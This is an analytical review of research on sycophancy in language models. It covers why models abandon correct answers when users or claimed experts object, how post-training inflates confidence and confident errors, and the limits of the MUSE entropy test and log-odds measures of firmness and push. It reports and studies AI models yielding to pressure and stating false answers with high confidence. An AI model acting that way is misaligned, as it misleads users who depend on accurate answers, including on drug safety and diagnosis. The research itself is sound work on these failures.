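Missing facts are common because a few subjects take up much of the training text. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training data for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. A few, including the United States and France, appeared very often, while most appeared far less. The researchers hypothesise that a model comparing two countries may favour the one mentioned more often, regardless of which answer is correct. If so, a model that knows little about a question could still lean clearly towards one answer.

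When sources conflict, training a model on more of the same sources will not make it more certain. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reproduced such conflicts by training two models, GPT2-XL and Qwen3-4B, on synthetic biographies that contradicted each other. A model trained on conflicting real-world sources would need some way to determine which source is reliable.

Outdated facts are hard to replace, especially those about rare entities. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the pretraining of several models on updated information and found that an entity's frequency was the strongest predictor of whether they learned or kept the update. The models learned facts about common entities but soon lost them. Their gains on rare entities were small and short-lived, and they never learned some of those facts. A user who corrects an outdated answer may well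 be right, in which case the model should yield.

Letter counting is a simple example of a missing skill. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Models read text in chunks such as "EEP", which makes letters hard to count directly. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Assuming the two models had similar training data, R1 succeeded because of its better method, and training V3 on more text about the word would have helped little.

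Repeated errors in training data cause the most trouble for anyone who uses uncertainty to detect gaps. Suppose nine in ten pages wrongly call the drug pair safe. A base model that reproduces the proportions in its training text will give "safe" a probability of 0.90, a lead of 2.2 in log-odds for the wrong answer. The model isn't unsure, even though the data are wrong, because its probabilities are calibrated to the text rather than to the facts.

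As *Innovation* (2026) points out, Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework counts anything the source could contain as a fact, so it has no separate notion of truth. The 2025 version of the framework separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains only valid statements. Kalai and colleagues recognise that real text also contains errors and that models copy them. They add that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

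### What post-training does to confidence

Early measurements suggested that a base model's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The 2023 GPT-4 technical report compared the model's calibration before and after reinforcement learning and found that the pretrained version was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

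Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the result from single letters to whole answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across four datasets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models were not.

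Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' good calibration by what pretraining rewards. If a model were 70% confident on questions that it got right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by lowering its confidence on them, and pretraining should produce such an easy improvement. This explanation applies only if the model can anticipate its own answer before it starts writing. Base models were also less well calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers prove part of the explanation and support the rest with weaker proofs and experiments.

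Supervised fine-tuning need not harm calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) notes that fine-tuning has the same objective as pretraining, which favours calibrated probabilities as long as the examples represent the task. That condition may be hard to meet, because examples that always answer firmly don't represent what the model doesn't know. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure before and after fine-tuning, and found that calibration improved in 104. The number of passes through the data also made a considerable difference.

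#### Confident errors

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the largest measured increase in confident errors. They asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 factual questions, and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the tuned versions made between 560 and 2,061 each.

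Correct answers also became more confident, so it helps to ask how often a confident answer was wrong. The counts give these shares:

| Model | Confident answers, base | Share wrong | Confident answers, tuned | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,475 | 3.9% | 5,499 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,935 | 2.6% | 6,908 | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,444 | 2.6% | 5,592 | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1,746 | 3.2% | 5,326 | 10.5% |
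| Qwen3 14B | 2,831 | 3.7% | 8,788 | 23.5% |

Confident answers from base models were almost always right. After post-training, between one in ten and one in four confident answers were wrong, and accuracy over all the questions fell by 8 to 11 points.

Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations and found no sign that it still represented the correct entity when it made a confident error. Many of these errors therefore look like knowledge gaps, although the model's confidence suggests that it knows the answer.

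Some of the increase in confident errors after tuning comes from the chat format rather than from changes to the weights. When Huang and colleagues gave the tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral 7B, against 63 for its base model, and from 637 to 108 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, against 18 for its base model. They conclude that the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but for Llama most of the excess disappeared when the chat format was removed. Chat-style answers could also contain more predictable words, which would raise confidence averaged over tokens without making the model surer of the fact. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing meanings, and they also find worse calibration after tuning.

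#### How preference optimisation sharpens answers

Following one line of Llama 3.1 models through its training stages, Huang and colleagues found that SFT narrowed the range of answers and preference optimisation then widened the lead of the top one. They trace the second effect to the objective that DPO uses. Let m be the scaled margin by which training has moved the preferred response ahead of the rejected one, compared with the starting model. The pressure to widen it further is proportional to:

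1 / (1 + e^m)

This is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when m reaches 2, and 0.02 when m reaches 4. It shrinks but never reaches zero, even if the model knows nothing that would justify preferring one response. The formula shows which way training pushes the margin, but not how far ordinary training moves it. When Huang and colleagues applied DPO to the tuned Mistral 7B, one pass through the data barely changed the number of confident errors (1,615 before, 1,630 after). Eight passes, which they ran as a stress test, raised it to 2,409. In Qwen3 8B, DPO did not make the margin grow uncontrollably.

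Human preferences may add to the effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews work suggesting that reward models often score confident responses higher, whether or not they are correct. It also describes "preference collapse", in which optimisation shifts probability onto the preferred answer and away from alternatives that may be right.

Training a model to agree does not necessarily damage its calibration, so we should not expect learned agreement to show up as poor calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on other questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the training was short and the model had resisted some of the wrong answers beforehand,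 so it may not have learned to agree strongly.

#### Scale and order

Post-training preserves information about uncertainty to the extent that the model still assigns lower probabilities to its poorly founded answers than to its well-founded ones. Suppose post-training triples the log-odds of each answer. An answer at 0.60 rises to 0.77, and one at 0.90 rises to 0.999. Both probabilities are now too high, but the answers keep their order, so a developer could correct the scale. On multiple-choice questions, Sahoo removed 40–64% of the calibration error by adjusting the output probabilities after training.

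Huang and colleagues found that, on open questions, tuned models had also largely lost the tendency to be more uncertain about wrong answers than right ones. They measured uncertainty by how much the meaning of repeated answers varied. A wrong answer had higher uncertainty than a right one 78% of the time for base models and 51% for tuned models, which is about chance. When they sampled ten more answers to each question that the models had confidently got wrong, the models repeated the same invented answer in 68% of cases.

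Released models also differ greatly in how certain they appear. Guo and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B chose the same option every time on about 90% of multiple-choice questions, while Olmo 3.1 32B and Mistral 3.2 24B did so on only 20–30%. Because these models are similar in size, differences in knowledge alone probably don't explain the gap.

A released model's confidence is therefore an unreliable measure of what it learned in pretraining. High confidence may reflect a fact that the training data covered well, but it may also reflect an error repeated in the data or a guess that post-training made the model surer of. Low confidence is probably better evidence. If post-training mostly makes models surer, then a model whose answer still varies from one sample to the next was probably unsure before post-training, unless the question was ambiguous.

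### Does a fact's frequency predict yielding?

Researchers have firmly linked a fact's frequency in training data to whether a model learns it. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes work by Kandpal and colleagues, who found that models answered questions more accurately when more pretraining documents were relevant to them. Removing those documents before training lowered accuracy, so the link is at least partly causal. Frequency alone doesn't determine what a model knows, however. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through pretraining and found that it kept forgetting some facts as it learned others.

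The link to confidence is less direct. Huang and colleagues sorted questions by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a rough proxy for how often the subject appears in training text. Base models gave low probabilities to answers about obscure subjects. Tuned models made most of their confident errors on subjects with 10 to 10,000 monthly views. Post-training therefore seems to hide uncertainty about thinly covered subjects, where users most need to see it.

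The nearest test of frequency against yielding comes from Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. They placed a sentence such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" before a question and measured how far it changed the model's answer. The measure, called susceptibility, is the average reduction in the uncertainty of the answer once the model has seen the sentence:

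susceptibility = H(answer) − H(answer, given the sentence)

H is entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads across answers. The researchers tested Pythia, a family of base models with public training data, using 600 sentences for each of 122 kinds of fact. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, entities that appeared more often in the training data had lower susceptibility. Preference training cannot explain this, because Pythia had none.

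But Du and colleagues did not test conversation. They put their sentences before the question, when there was no user to agree with and the model had not yet answered, so the experiment is closer to a test of deference than of capitulation. A model might also treat a written statement as information but "Are you sure?" as a request to reconsider.

No published study appears to have counted how often a fact occurs in the training data and then measured how readily a model drops it when a user objects. Guo and colleagues attribute their models' uncertainty partly to thin coverage in the training data, but they did not measure that coverage. The claim that models yield because of thin coverage therefore combines the finding that models learn rare facts less well with the separate finding that they give up weakly held answers more easily.

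## Can measuring uncertainty before the pushback separate the causes?

If a model yields because it lacks knowledge, its answers should already vary before the user objects, whereas a model that has learned to agree should sometimes yield even on answers that never vary. Guo and colleagues used this reasoning to build a test called MUSE (Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation). They found both patterns in released models, and attribute the first to gaps in knowledge and the second to sycophancy learned in alignment training. Both patterns are clear in most of the models, but each is weaker evidence for its proposed cause than this interpretation suggests.

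MUSE measures uncertainty before the pushback because a user's message can distort the measurement. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani warn in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* that models may be overconfident in wrong solutions that a user has suggested.

### How the test works

Guo and colleagues start with multiple-choice questions that have ten options. They cut each question to four options, the correct answer and three wrong ones picked at random, and have the model answer it many times with random sampling switched on. If p(a) is the share of samples that choose option a, the entropy of the answers is:

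H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Suppose an assistant answers a question about two drugs 100 times. If it chooses "dangerous" every time, H is 0. If it chooses "dangerous" 70 times and "safe" 30 times, then:

H = −(0.70 × log₂ 0.70 + 0.30 × log₂ 0.30) = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits

An even split across four options would give the maximum of 2 bits.

In the second step, the model gives an answer and then sees a fifth option, which is wrong. The model is then told to consider the new option, re-evaluate the question and choose between its first answer and the new one. The switch rate is the share of cases in which it takes the new option. The correct answer was among the first four, so switching can never improve the answer.

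The researchers tested six open models of 24 to 70 billion parameters (Mistral 3.2, Gemma 3, Granite 4.1, Qwen 2.5, Olmo 3.1 and Llama 3.3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They used four sets of questions. Two came from MedXpertQA, an expert-level medical benchmark, with 921 questions on diagnosis and 631 on treatment, and two from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic benchmark, with 844 questions on economics and 789 on business. All the models answered without writing out their reasoning. The researchers drew 100 samples per question from the open models. To save money, they drew 50 per question from GPT-5.4 and used only 300 questions from each set.

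Guo and colleagues call switching answers at zero entropy "pure sycophancy", arguing that the model was certain, so only the conversation could have made it switch. They call switching at any higher entropy "uncertainty-driven conformity".

### What it found

Models switched more often on questions where their samples had varied. The table gives the average switch rates across the seven models. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of all switching exceeds what the zero-entropy rate would produce.

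| Question set | All questions | Zero entropy | Above zero | Excess as a share of all switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.6% | 7% |
| Treatment | 26.6% | 24.5% | 35.1% | 8% |
| Economics | 12.6% | 10.1% | 37.6% | 20% |
| Business | 19.2% | 16.2% | 29.9% | 16% |

The largest difference was in economics, where Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7.0% of the questions it always answered the same way and 77.2% of the others. But for some models, being unsure made little difference. Olmo 3.1 switched slightly less often on business questions when it was unsure (4.6% against 4.9%), and Granite 4.1 switched on about 25% of diagnosis questions either way.

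Guo and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests overestimate sycophancy because they count every switch, but in their figures the overestimate averages only two or three percentage points. For diagnosis it is 2.3 points (31.3 − 29.0), or 7% of all switching. That share ranges from just below zero for Olmo on business to about 32% for Mistral on economics and GPT-5.4 on business.

The excess is small because most models were unsure on only a minority of questions. Llama's overall switch rate on economics was 9.9%, which implies that it was unsure on about 4% of the questions, or roughly 35 of the 844. If a developer could make the model as steady on those 35 as on the rest, its switch rate would fall only to 7.0%. So if zero entropy meant that a model knew the answer, filling knowledge gaps would not prevent most of the switching. The main weakness of the method is that a model with zero entropy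 may not know the answer.

### What identical answers can hide

A hundred identical answers do not prove that a model would never give a different one. If it had a 3% chance of answering differently each time, all 100 samples would still agree about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). By the usual 95% standard, then, zero variation rules out only chances above about 3%, or above about 6% for GPT-5.4, which had 50 samples. A model with a 1% chance of answering differently would appear certain 37% of the time with 100 samples and 61% of the time with 50. Ruling out a chance of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 samples.

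This matters because an answer's lead can be modest even when the alternatives have a small probability. An answer with a probability of 0.97 leads by 3.5 in log-odds, while one with 0.999 leads by 6.9. MUSE may put both in the zero-entropy group, even though a message strong enough to overturn the first might not overturn the second.

The measurement also misses any uncertainty about the option the user will suggest, because that option is left off the list. For example, an assistant given all ten options might choose "dangerous" 60% of the time and "safe if taken hours apart" 40% of the time. If MUSE holds back the second option, the assistant may choose "dangerous" in every sample and score zero for uncertainty. If it then switches when the user suggests the second option, MUSE attributes the switch entirely to sycophancy, even though the assistant would have chosen that option 40% of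 the time without pushback.

One of Guo and colleagues' experiments shows that the choice of suggestion matters. They ranked the wrong options by how often the model chose each when all ten were available. They then held back either the most often chosen wrong option or the least often chosen one, and suggested it to the model. Most models switched more often when the suggestion was the most often chosen wrong option, including at zero entropy. The researchers take this to mean that plausible suggestions increase sycophancy, but hidden uncertainty about the held-back option would produce the same result. The problem should be milder in the main experiment, because a randomly chosen suggestion is the model's most often chosen wrong option only one time in nine.

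#### Errors that never vary

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such errors self-consistent. They took a model's most likely answer to each question and sampled 15 more at a moderate temperature. A wrong answer counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Scaling up therefore mostly removes errors that entropy can reveal, which leaves a larger share of undetectable errors among those that remain.

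If a model gives up a self-consistent error under pressure, MUSE again records pure sycophancy, even though the model had no right answer to defend. Guo and colleagues chose not to separate right from wrong first answers because the right answers aren't available to a model in use. That choice is reasonable for measuring a model's behavior but poor for finding its cause. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) counts unsupported yielding only when the model's first answer was right and the user offers no new information. It tests separately whether a model that was wrong corrects itself when given evidence.

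Hidden ignorance is probably more common on hard questions. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. The MUSE results would fit that pattern, since switching at zero entropy was most common on the two expert-level medical sets. But medical questions differ from the others in more than difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

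Rates of "pure sycophancy" are also hard to compare between models, because post-training can make a model repeat its guesses. Gemma 3 scored zero on far more questions than Olmo 3.1 did, so their rates are based on quite different sets of questions.

### Is yielding at zero entropy sycophancy?

Even a model that is certain of its first answer may have a legitimate reason to switch, because MUSE adds an option that was not among the original choices. A model can be confident that "dangerous" is the best of four answers without being confident that it is the best of five.

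The main experiment also applied very little social pressure, because the prompt asked the model to consider an alternative option without saying that anyone believed it. Guo and colleagues tested stronger wording separately. In one version the user believed the new option was correct, and in another an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had suggested it. Switching generally rose with the claimed expertise. On economics questions, authority raised the zero-entropy rate in Mistral and Qwen, made GPT-5.4 more responsive to its own uncertainty, and had both effects in Olmo.

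The researchers describe this as a weakness caused by alignment training. But a physician's opinion is evidence about a diagnosis, so giving it some weight isn't necessarily flattery. Yao and colleagues showed that base models also give more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger, so alignment training can't be the whole explanation. MUSE tested no base models, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

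Language models can change their answers to match a suggestion even when it isn't attributed to anyone. Hu and Qu (2026) tested this in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* with six post-trained models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After each model had answered, they inserted six unattributed lines of the form "The answer is B", where B was the wrong option that the model rated highest. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to double-check. Attributing the lines to a panel of experts raised the rate to 79.4%, but attributing them to numbered people lowered it to 57.4%.

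The models seemed to treat the lines as evidence. In a smaller comparison using two of the models, the rate was 97% for bare assertions and 52% when the prompt described the same text as an unrelated random string. Asserting an option that did not exist had little effect. High confidence gave limited protection, since bare assertions still overturned 52–70% of correct answers that started with a probability above 0.99.

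So a confident model's switch to another answer does not show learned agreement, but Hu and Qu's result doesn't rule it out either. A chat model normally receives its instructions from a user, so it may treat unattributed text in the prompt as the user's view. Their models were also much smaller than those in MUSE, and six repetitions of a wrong answer are an unusual kind of pressure.

*BASIL* (2025) proposes separating the two influences by presenting the same evidence neutrally, as a third party's view, and as the user's own view. It counts as sycophancy only the extra change that occurs because the user is the source. MUSE makes no such comparison, so its zero-entropy rate combines the effect of a new option with the effect of a person suggesting it.

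### Is yielding under uncertainty a knowledge gap?

The second label also has problems. Even if yielding came only from alignment training, it could still depend on how unsure the model was, because a push of constant size would overturn more of the weakly held answers. This contradicts Guo and colleagues' argument that such yielding would not depend on the model's uncertainty.

The link between uncertainty and yielding also appears when no fact is missing. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) found it in moral judgments. They gave eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 240 short first-person stories and asked whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. They sampled each verdict 21 times, then replayed one of the model's answers with and without a line in which the user said they were fairly confident of the opposite verdict. To isolate the effect of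 the user's opinion, they subtracted the changes that occurred without the line.

Across the ten pooled models, the effect was about 40 percentage points larger on stories where at least four of the 21 samples had disagreed with the rest than on stories where all had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 91.7 points on the ten most divided stories and 17.5 points on the unanimous ones. More pretraining text would not obviously settle whether these actions were wrong, so much of the uncertainty probably came from the questions themselves.

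Stories on which all 21 samples agreed still produced about half of the total effect in the three models that the user's opinion moved most. As in MUSE, a lot of yielding occurred where the samples showed no doubt. But Huang and Zhang point out that 21 unanimous samples are compatible with up to a 13% chance of the opposite verdict.

An unsure model can also yield more than its uncertainty justifies. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and calculated its confidence from token probabilities, which they adjusted to match its accuracy. Then they told it that another language model preferred the other latitude, and how often that adviser was right.

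With two options, a model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. An adviser who is right 60% of the time should not overturn an answer held with 80% confidence. When the researchers hid the model's first answer from it, however, it went on switching at much higher confidence than that:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which the model should switch | Confidence below which it usually switched |
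|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time provides no information, yet its advice usually overturned answers held with up to 77% confidence. Averaged over all levels of adviser accuracy, the model changed its answer under opposing advice 39% of the time when its first answer was visible and 85% when it was hidden. The adviser was a machine rather than a user, so the excess switching need not come from a tendency to please users. But missing knowledge cannot explain it, because the calculation already accounts for the model's confidence. MUSE would count all of this switching as uncertainty-driven.

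### Would another measure of uncertainty work better?

Token probabilities solve the sampling problem. On a multiple-choice question, a single run of the model gives the exact probability of every option, including the suggested one if it is on the original list. This is precise enough to tell 0.97 from 0.999. Yao and colleagues measure firmness this way. The method is harder to use on open questions, where probability depends on wording as well as meaning, and on closed models whose developers don't release the probabilities.

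But exact probabilities don't always predict yielding well. In Hu and Qu's experiment, initial confidence predicted which answers would flip with a median AUROC of only 0.62. AUROC is the chance that a measure rates a random answer that flipped as more likely to flip than a random answer that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Any model can be asked to state its confidence, but the rating may measure something other than how likely its answer is to be right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked four models to answer questions and rate their confidence, then later showed each model its answer and let it either give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". Token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62–0.80, while stated confidence on a labelled scale reached only 0.53–0.65.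 In nearly every test, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right.

Stated confidence might therefore predict yielding quite well but do little to explain it. If it partly measures a readiness to stand by an answer, we learn little about what models know from finding that those with low stated confidence yield more often. This remains an inference, because Kumaran measured withholding rather than yielding to an objection.

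The timing of the measurement matters, whichever measure a researcher chooses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that models gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical answers presented as the user's. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tracked several signals in the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. As the user kept talking, the model's stated confidence fell even when its accuracy did not. The probability it assigned to its answer often rose on the same turns, and its estimate of whether the answer was true barely moved unless the user argued for a wrong one. Two researchers who measured confidence after the pushback could therefore easily reach opposite conclusions, depending on which signal they used.

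None of the usual measures handles consistent errors well. Tan and colleagues tested five methods on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions. The table gives the range of AUROC for telling correct answers from each kind of error.

| Measure | How it works | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Averages over the words of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
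| P(True) | Asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability of "true" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | Samples answers, groups them by meaning and computes entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | Trains a classifier on the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe with a second model | Adds activations from another model reading the same answer | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

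Semantic entropy would extend MUSE to open questions, and it is the best untrained method for errors that vary across samples. It fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for their lack of variation. Probes do better but need access to the model's activations and to answers labeled right or wrong.

A second model helps because different models tend to make different consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) use this in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, with a method that needs only the text of the answers:

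epistemic uncertainty = similarity among the model's own answers − their similarity to other models' answers

If an assistant always gives the same answer about the two drugs, its similarity to itself is 1. If its average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.4, its epistemic uncertainty is the difference, 0.6, even though its entropy is zero. In tests on five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this score separated wrong answers from right ones best when the model's own answers hardly varied, the case in which MUSE provides no information.

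Hamidieh and colleagues treat variation among one model's answers as aleatoric uncertainty, whereas Guo and colleagues treat it as epistemic. Either missing knowledge or an ambiguous question could cause the variation, so the variation alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

Comparing models has limits too. Models trained on the same web pages can share an error, so their agreement doesn't prove they know the answer. A model may also disagree with the others because it alone learned a rare fact. Still, the comparison could help divide MUSE's zero-entropy group. Abandoning a correct answer that other models also give is better evidence that a model yielded despite knowing the answer than abandoning an answer that no other model gives.

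## Was the answer weakly held, or was the push strong?

Researchers cannot tell from a flip rate alone whether a model held its answers weakly or the user pushed hard. They have to measure the model's preference before and after the pressure.

### When an answer flips

Firmness and push are both in log-odds, so one can simply subtract them:

lead after the message = firmness − push

The suggested answer can overtake the original one only if the push is at least as large as the firmness. If a user's insistence lowers the original answer's lead by 2 units on any question, a lead of 0.5 for "dangerous" becomes a deficit of 1.5, while a lead of 5 falls to 3.

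The rule assumes that the model gives its most likely answer. If it samples instead, a few answers will change even though the original answer remains the most likely, because the same push raises the chance of "safe" on the firm question from 0.7% to 4.7%. The rule also covers only the original answer and the suggested one. A bare objection doesn't suggest an answer, so it may weaken the original until some other answer becomes the most likely.

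A low flip rate can therefore reflect confidence rather than resistance to influence. For example, suppose assistant A's answers to ten questions about common drugs each have a lead of 5, and a user's disagreement reduces that lead by 4. A never flips on these questions. Disagreement reduces assistant B's lead by only 1, but B flips on four of the ten questions because its lead on those is just 0.5. A developer comparing flip rates would choose A, although users sway it four times as much. On rare drugs, where A's lead is only 1, it would flip every time.

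Log-odds suit this comparison because equal steps correspond to equally strong evidence, as *Pander Score* (2026) explains. A move from 50% to 55% is 0.2 units in log-odds, while a move from 95% to 99% is 1.65 units, even though it is smaller in percentage points.

Even a careful comparison that counts only final answers may fail to separate how firmly a model held its answer from how hard it was pushed. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) nudged models towards an answer and then away from it, a method that doesn't require knowing the right answer. On moral dilemmas from Reddit, Mistral Large 3 chose a verdict about 3.3 times as often when the wording favoured it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 1.3 times as often. But each model gave a single answer per prompt, so a high score could come from weak initial preferences, strong influence or both. Scores were higher when models had to choose the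 better of two long answers. Bhalla and Gligorić suggest that these judgments were more ambiguous, which would mean the models held those answers less firmly.

### Fifty-six models under pressure

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) separately measured how firmly models held an answer and how strongly pressure pushed them, using 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered the right answer and one plausible wrong answer. The researchers measured the log-odds between the two under a neutral prompt, then again with a line of pressure added. They also swapped the order of the options and averaged the results, in case a model favoured one position.

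Two filters limited the test to facts the models seemed to have learned. A model had to favor the right answer under the neutral prompt and produce it in its own words in at least one of 20 attempts. One in 20 is a low threshold, but the median question had 19 correct attempts. About a quarter of the included questions had fewer than ten, so the test includes some weakly held answers.

Eight of the 13 kinds of pressure endorsed the wrong answer. The other five were controls that endorsed neither answer and instead described the user, for example as a child or a professor, or hinted at a reward.

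| Pressure | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the wrong answer | 55% |
| A random person endorses it | 46% |
| A majority endorses it | 21% |
| The user believes it, from "very unsure" to "very sure" | 17%, 24%, 34%, 47% |
| The user offers money for it | 33% |
| Each of the five controls | Below 1% |

The researchers measured firmness before applying any pressure, so it is the same in every row, and the differences between rows come from the push alone. A professor's status had almost no effect until someone endorsed an answer. Because the pressure came before the model answered, these are rates of deference rather than capitulation, and they may not apply when a user objects after the model answers.

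#### What post-training changed

De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its fully post-trained version, which they call instruction-tuned. On identical questions, the flip rate fell from 23.3% in the base models to 16.3% in the tuned ones. Firmness rose by a median of 10.75 units, which multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by about 47,000. The push also grew, by a median of 2.67.

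Some of that growth is only a change of scale. The tuned models' leads varied 3.9 times as much across questions as the base models' did. If training multiplied every lead and every push by 3.9, a lead of 1 facing a push of 0.8 would become a lead of 3.9 facing a push of 3.1, and the same answers would flip as before. De Marez and colleagues therefore also divided each model's leads and pushes by the spread of its leads. On that scale, firmness still rose by 1.10 standard deviations. Sensitivity to pressure improved by only 0.15, which they could not distinguish from zero once they allowed for the choice of models.

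The tuned models thus flipped less often because they were more confident, and they were not detectably harder to influence relative to their confidence. De Marez and colleagues argue that the raw gain of 10.75 is still the relevant figure for preventing flips, because flips depend on raw log-odds. But the part of the gain that comes from rescaling doesn't prevent any flips, because the push grows with it.

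A model that holds its answers more firmly doesn't necessarily know more, either. Huang and colleagues found that post-training also made models more confident in wrong answers. The filters removed every question on which the model preferred the wrong answer, so extra confidence could only help in this test. De Marez and colleagues warn that training a model to be less overconfident might remove some of this protection against yielding.

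Some small models also showed the opposite of the average effect. Tuning lowered the flip rate under the most effective pressure in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth, Qwen3-14B, was the only one above 7 billion. Among models below 7 billion parameters, tuning raised the rate by a median of 42 percentage points in those it made worse and lowered it by a median of 9 in those it improved. In models of up to 2 billion parameters, sensitivity rose even relative to their confidence.

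The seven-point average improvement is therefore a poor prediction of how much any particular model will improve. It also comes from only 87 distinct questions, although these produced 28,704 comparisons across models and kinds of pressure.

The improvement also depended on the type of pressure. Tuning reduced flips by 9.1 points when the user stated a belief and by 6.3 when the prompt cited other people, but by only 0.7 for bribes, even though firmness increased by the same amount in all three cases. Under bribery, tuning prevented 327 of the base models' flips but introduced 301 new ones. Most answers became harder to flip, but only those near the threshold could change the flip rate, and they moved in both directions.

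### Does yielding that rises with uncertainty show a second cause?

The threshold rule is also relevant to MUSE, in which most models switched more often when they were unsure. Guo and colleagues infer from this that uncertainty is a second cause of switching, separate from alignment training.

But a single learned push of fixed size would produce the same slope. The table assumes a push of 2 on every question, two possible answers, and an assistant that samples between them.

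| Lead before the message | Entropy before, in bits | Chance of the user's answer before | Chance after a push of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 4.7% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 12% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 38% | 82% |

The chance of yielding rises from under 1% to 82% even though the push stays the same, so this rise doesn't show that the model has a separate tendency to consult the user when it is unsure.

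A fixed push is harder to reconcile with the exceptions, Olmo 3.1 on business questions and Granite 4.1 on diagnosis, where uncertainty had little effect on yielding. Either the push was larger when these models were more certain of their answers, or entropy, which MUSE measures without the suggested option, was a poor guide to how strongly they preferred their own answer to that option.

To separate the readings, researchers would need to measure the push on each question. They could show all five options from the start and record the log-odds between the model's choice and the option they plan to suggest, both before and after suggesting it. If the push is about equal on weak and firm answers, one tendency is enough to explain the slope. If it is larger on weak answers, the model gives users more weight when it knows less, which needs further explanation. Yao and colleagues found that suggestions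 shift firm and weak answers alike.

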